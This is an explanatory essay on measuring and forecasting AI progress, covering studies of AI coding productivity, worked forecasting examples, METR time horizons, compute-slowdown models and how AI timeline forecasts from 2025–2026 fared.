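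The loss of human review may be smaller elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a 2026 study of code from 224 organisations, found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-written ones, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

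Writing more code also doesn't produce proportionally more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, matching each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone.

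| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because they still have to review the code, combine it and decide when to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code and this human effort, which means more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

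If code and human effort have equal weight (an assumption for illustration), an elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3),

with both inputs starting at 1. Doubling the amount of code while people put in the same effort raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. Agents would have to take over more of the later work, or people would have to move into it, for output to rise much further.

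The same study found more new apps in several large app stores, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the three months after release. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

### Why the demonstrations and the studies differ

The demonstrations may make AI look more capable than it is. Experts at Anthropic chose projects that suited the models and had unusually good tests, and they could spend far more than an ordinary programmer. Other attempts may have failed without anyone writing about them. Most programming also involves deciding what to build, and neither project required much of that.

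Ordinary use may also lag behind what the models can already do. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers with access to Claude Code and no spending limit used an average of $856 worth each in April 2026. At that rate, a developer would take 16 years to spend what the Bun port cost in 11 days. Their productivity gains also grew over at least nine months of use, which could mean that people need time to learn the tools. But the models improved over the same months, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

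AI raised the company's output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the second figure could be due to chance. Bun would have counted as old, because Sumner started it in 2021. His project suggests that agents can handle old code if it has thorough tests and someone designs a process around them. Few old programs are likely to have tests as extensive as Bun's, so many companies would have to write them first.

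Some of the disagreement also comes from what the studies count. In the GitHub data, a project like the Bun port would add about a million lines, thousands of commits and a single release. That release fixes 128 bugs and makes several common workloads 2% to 5% faster, but in a count of releases it would count the same as a one-line correction. The 30% figure could therefore understate the value of what programmers finished. The count of commits can overstate it, because many of the port's commits repaired code that the agents had written a few days earlier.

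## How to forecast what one factor will add

The choice of measure affects forecasts as much as it affects studies of past gains. A forecast of what a new method or a larger data centre will add should therefore start from a stated measure and its recent trend. Most of the remaining work is finding out how much of the expected gain that trend already includes.

### A worked example

Suppose a company announces a pretraining method that gets the usual results with a fifth of the compute (an invented figure), and commentators predict a large jump in capabilities within a year. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so someone unaware of the method would forecast another 14 points over the next year.

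By the formula in the first section, a fivefold gain equals 7.1 months of progress if effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, or 4.9 months if it grows 50-fold. At 14 points a year, that would add 6 to 8 points to the forecast.

However, the method reduces only pretraining compute. If pretraining takes 75% of the company's training compute and RL takes the other 25%, a model that used to need 100 units of compute now needs 15 for pretraining and 25 for RL, or 40 in total. Training as a whole is 2.5 times as efficient, and RL is the next bottleneck because it now uses the most compute.

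The trend also includes the better training methods that researchers find every year. Suppose these usually make training 1.5 times as efficient, while work on data and other software doubles its efficiency, for a threefold gain in total. The same researchers spent this year on the new method, so its 2.5-fold gain replaces their usual 1.5-fold gain. This makes the year's total gain 2.5 / 1.5, or about 1.67, times the usual total.

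The company also took engineers off data work to get the method running at full scale. The other software work therefore improves efficiency 1.8-fold this year instead of twofold, which leaves an extra gain of 1.5-fold.

| | Gain | Months of progress (15-fold yearly growth) | Months of progress (50-fold yearly growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed for pretraining | 5× | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| For training as a whole | 2.5× | 4.1 | 2.8 |
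| Beyond the usual gain from training methods | 1.67× | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| After the loss of data work | 1.5× | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The forecast rises from 14 points to about 16. It could also fall, because many methods that work in small tests fail in large runs. If this one fails, the company would miss its usual gain from training methods and lose some data work, which would put it about two months behind its own trend. Companies reduce this risk by first testing a method at several intermediate sizes.

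Over several years, it matters more whether the gain can be repeated. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, illustrates this. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and horizons had been doubling every 218 days. At that rate, a one-month horizon was about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. A one-off advance that doubled the horizon would bring that date forward by 218 days, while an advance that cut the doubling time to four months would bring it forward by about two years.

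The invented method is closer to a one-off. Another fivefold improvement in pretraining would cut pretraining from 15 units to 3 and the total from 40 to 28, a 1.4-fold gain. That is slightly less than training methods add in an ordinary year.

A forecaster should also write down in advance what result would prove the forecast wrong. If the whole fivefold gain were extra, the best score could rise by about 22 points in a year, compared with 16 after the deductions. The uncertainty interval for a single model can be about 4 points wide, so a rise of 20 points or more would be strong evidence that the deductions were too large. Showing that the method caused the rise would still require a controlled comparison of two models.

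### The chance of a break in the trend

These deductions assume that the method is an ordinary advance, but a few advances have been much larger. In his September 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counted perhaps two massive breaks in AI's trend in about 20 years. He listed deep learning at scale, which began with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and "maybe" the scaling up of generative pretraining, which began with OpenAI's GPT-1. He thought reasoning models had probably caused somewhat above-trend progress in 2025, but not a massive break.

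If breaks happen at random at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−rt). One break every ten years gives a 26% chance over three years. Greenblatt was also sympathetic to rates of one in 20 years and one in 7 years, which give 14% and 35%.

A rate based on two events is very uncertain. Even if the constant-rate assumption is right, the standard 95% interval for the three-year chance runs from about 4% to 66%. The count also depends on judgement. Adding reasoning models as a third break would raise the chance to 36%, and dropping the doubtful second one would lower it to 14%. The starting date matters too, since a count that began with AlexNet in 2012 would have two breaks in 13 years instead of 20.

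The rate may not be constant. Far more people now search for new methods than in 2012, and they have far more chips. This should make discoveries more frequent, but the remaining discoveries may be harder to make. A jump also has to be larger than before to count as a massive break, because the ordinary trend is now so fast.

The 26% is the chance that some advance breaks the trend, and the chance for any particular advance is much lower. Suppose ten methods a year look as promising as the invented one, and one of them breaks the trend each decade. Each method then has about a 1% chance of breaking it. Greenblatt recommends giving every prominent advance some chance of breaking the trend, though he thinks he gave larger RL runs too high a chance in early 2025.

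### Extending the total or modelling the inputs

The worked example started from a trend in the total and adjusted it. A forecaster can instead predict how each input will grow and then work out what the inputs will produce together.

An advantage of extending the trend in total progress is that forecasters don't need to know where the next gains will come from. In 2023, a list of the main inputs would probably have left out long chains of reasoning learned through RL. A forecaster who drew a line through past scores didn't need to foresee them, because earlier progress had also depended on ideas that nobody had foreseen.

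Progress can also depend on an input that is about to run out, such as a rise in RL's share of training compute, without the trend showing it. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), the LessWrong post that predicted a slowdown for this reason, estimates that if horizons double every 3.5 months instead of every 7 for two years, they end up about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. That gain equals about two years of progress at the older rate, and models keep it even if growth then returns to normal.

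An input model can predict such a slowdown only if it contains the right inputs and combines them correctly. METR's 2025 paper reasons about inputs informally. METR expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons, and more investment in algorithms to partly offset this. It also thought that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed up progress. By mid-2026 the best models were near that level, and METR soon reported that AI had probably accelerated Anthropic's research, which no one could have predicted by extrapolating from earlier horizons.

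### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built an input model to find out what would happen to time horizons if companies could no longer increase compute so quickly. In the model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come only from experiments, which also need compute. Once growth has settled down,

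growth of horizon = *e* × (growth of training compute + *r* × growth of experimental compute),

where each growth rate is the yearly change in a logarithm. The constant *e* measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute, and *r* here is the returns to research effort from the section on Claude Mythos, with compute as the only effort that counts. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a company's compute, both terms grow at the same rate. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the horizon.

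The model works only if *e* is constant. Whitfill and his colleagues checked this in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share training methods. A single value of *e*, about 0.45, fitted both families well. At that value, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. They don't consider this decisive, because two families are a small sample and the largest models did slightly worse than the fitted line predicted.

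The forecast used OpenAI's spending projections, which the press had reported in September 2025. These implied that compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. The model predicted that a one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033, while the simple trend gave 2029. At 80% success, the model's date was seven years later than the trend's.

The delay is longer at 80% because models reach that milestone later, so more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown begins. Suppose that horizons double every 7 months before the slowdown and every 14 months once it begins. A milestone that requires two doublings after that point arrives 14 months late, and one that requires six arrives 42 months late.

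Adding human researchers to the model changes little. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Whether *e* declines as models get larger matters more, and there is weak evidence that it does. If so, the compute slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

The 2033 date already looks too late. Whitfill and his colleagues based it on the seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025, but horizons have doubled about every four months since mid-2024. If the best horizon was around 16 hours in mid-2026, reaching a month of work (167 hours) would take 3.4 more doublings, or 14 months at the recent pace and 24 at the old one. Models would then reach the milestone by about mid-2028 at either pace, too early for a slowdown starting that year to delay it much. A slowdown could still delay milestones that require longer horizons or higher success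 rates.

The assumption of proportional growth has also failed recently. *METR Time Horizons* points out that horizons grew faster in 2024 and 2025 without any faster growth in compute costs, probably because companies were moving compute into RL. The model has no separate term for RL, so it couldn't have predicted this. Whitfill and his colleagues also say that they rule out a software intelligence explosion, because they treat compute as the only limit on finding better algorithms. Their result is best read as an estimate of how much a compute slowdown would slow horizon growth if nothing else changed.

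### The inputs of the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model in which AI can speed up AI research. One of the model's milestones is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much effective compute such a system would need and when a company will have that much. In the model, effective compute grows faster as AI takes over more of the research.

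The weak point has been the estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they originally derived it from METR's time horizons. But nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases, and different assumptions lead to very different dates.

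In August 2026 the group added revenue and coding uplift as alternatives. Uplift is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. An AI that doesn't help has an uplift of 1, so the group subtracts 1 before extrapolating. An increase in uplift from 1.5 to 2 therefore counts as one doubling, from 0.5 to 1. If an automated coder required an uplift of 5 (an invented figure), reaching it would take two more doublings, from 1 to 2 and then to 4.

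This relies on a survey instead of a horizon, and both are uncertain. Infobae reports that in informal Slack polls in October, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because people gave them little thought.

The model failed a test within three months. METR's findings in November implied that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the most aggressive of the team's August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by then. The model had included AI assistance as a factor, so the error was in the predicted size and timing of that factor's effect.

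The group immediately responded by keeping only the model's simulated futures that match METR's estimate. This is reasonable if the model is basically sound. If it isn't, the remaining futures are a small, unusual selection that may match the estimate for the wrong reasons. In these futures, the median date for an AI that can replace human researchers is February 2027. The median is later when the futures must also match a smaller speed-up in May. Lifland and his colleagues also tried simpler extrapolations, which give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

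### How earlier forecasts turned out

In mid-January, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of 2026, with a range from about 15 to 40. By early March she considered this much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, although the interval ran from 5 to 66. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she explained that the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

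She had started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised her estimate slightly in case the faster recent trend was real. If she had continued the faster trend, doubling every four months from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours in November 2025, she would have forecast about 48 hours for the end of 2026.

Cotra also doubts that the measure will still mean much at such lengths, because people can divide most year-long projects into smaller tasks. If AI agents can do the same, those that reliably complete two-week tasks might be able to complete much larger projects, and measured horizons could rise very suddenly.

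In August she scored ten other forecasts in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models. The forecasts covered playing games, organising events, making videos, designing games and mathematics. For each subject, she had chosen one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with a 20% chance. By August, AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, playing a Pokémon game as well as a typical ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematics olympiad. It had arguably done two other tasks, making a simple visual novel and producing a result good enough for a top mathematics journal, but it had not organised a wedding.

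Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of successes doesn't clearly show this. Her probabilities imply about five successes by the end of the year. After 60% of the forecast period there had been two to four, which is close to what we would expect if her forecasts were accurate. Her conclusion therefore depends on her judgement of how close the other tasks were to success. She also chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

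Larger groups forecast benchmark results less accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). Members of the public answer the same questions. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a panellist, compared these forecasts with the results. Most people had expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The actual score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

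Todd made two mistakes that others probably shared. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends, much as Cotra did later. He also expected scores to rise by equal numbers of points, but when scores are low and growing exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

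His comparison is informal, and the misses aren't independent, since a single wrong guess about the trend would make many forecasts too low. It also mostly covers benchmarks and company revenue. Todd and most of the other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. The record is therefore a good reason to raise forecasts for benchmarks, but a much weaker reason to expect sudden changes in the wider economy.

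One well-known forecast was too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI surpassing human researchers within about two years. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the group estimated progress at about two thirds of the pace it had expected. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes 18 months. By August, according to Todd, the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. In November the group calculated that the speed-up from AI assistance was five months ahead of the scenario. Both results can be right, because the pace of progress and the speed-up from AI assistance are different measures.

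### Where forecasters disagree now

Ord expects progress to slow from 2027. In a 2026 forum discussion, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he predicts that companies will find the best balance of pretraining, RL and inference compute, and will then have to expand all three together. Progress would then resemble a mixture of 2025 and the slower years from 2022 to 2024.

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the slowdown would come sooner, in 2026 or 2027. Readers of the post noticed that the 80% horizon seemed to have already returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model, and some suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% results. But the best score on the Epoch index kept rising at its usual rate through 2026, so any slowdown that has started isn't visible there.

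In their November update, Lifland and his colleagues now forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

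These dates have moved a lot in one year. In February, the group expected AI to match people across most intellectual work between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved in April from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he still gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but forecasts that move this much will probably move again.

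The latest change depends mainly on METR's report, and METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true pace was only 1.3 times its historical rate, or as much as 3 times. If it was 1.3, and AI assistance accounted for 80% of the excess, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.24. Greenblatt had already expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), so most of the reason for the new dates would disappear. Scripps News reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said publicly that it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

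thezvi thinks the report should have surprised nobody, and that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He stresses that METR found no major limit on algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months. However, METR's view of these limits changed several times during its investigation, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. Anthropic also removed the analysis from the public version, so outsiders can't judge whether the limits that Ord expects are among those METR examined.

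Scores from 2027 should help decide between these views. The Epoch index would rise by about 8 points that year if progress returned to its pre-2024 rate, about 11 if the rate were an even mix of old and new, 14 if progress stayed steady, and 28 if its pace doubled. With one year of data, we could easily distinguish a rise of 8 points from one of 28, but probably not 11 from 14. A faster pace inside Anthropic might also take months to show up in the index, which doesn't include the company's newest models until it releases them.

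Deliberate delays could make the result harder to interpret. Anthropic's chief executive has called on the industry to slow down, and the fast forecasts apply only if it doesn't. If companies hold back training runs in 2027 and scores rise more slowly, the slower rise won't show that RL has run out of easy gains or that AI can't speed up its own development.
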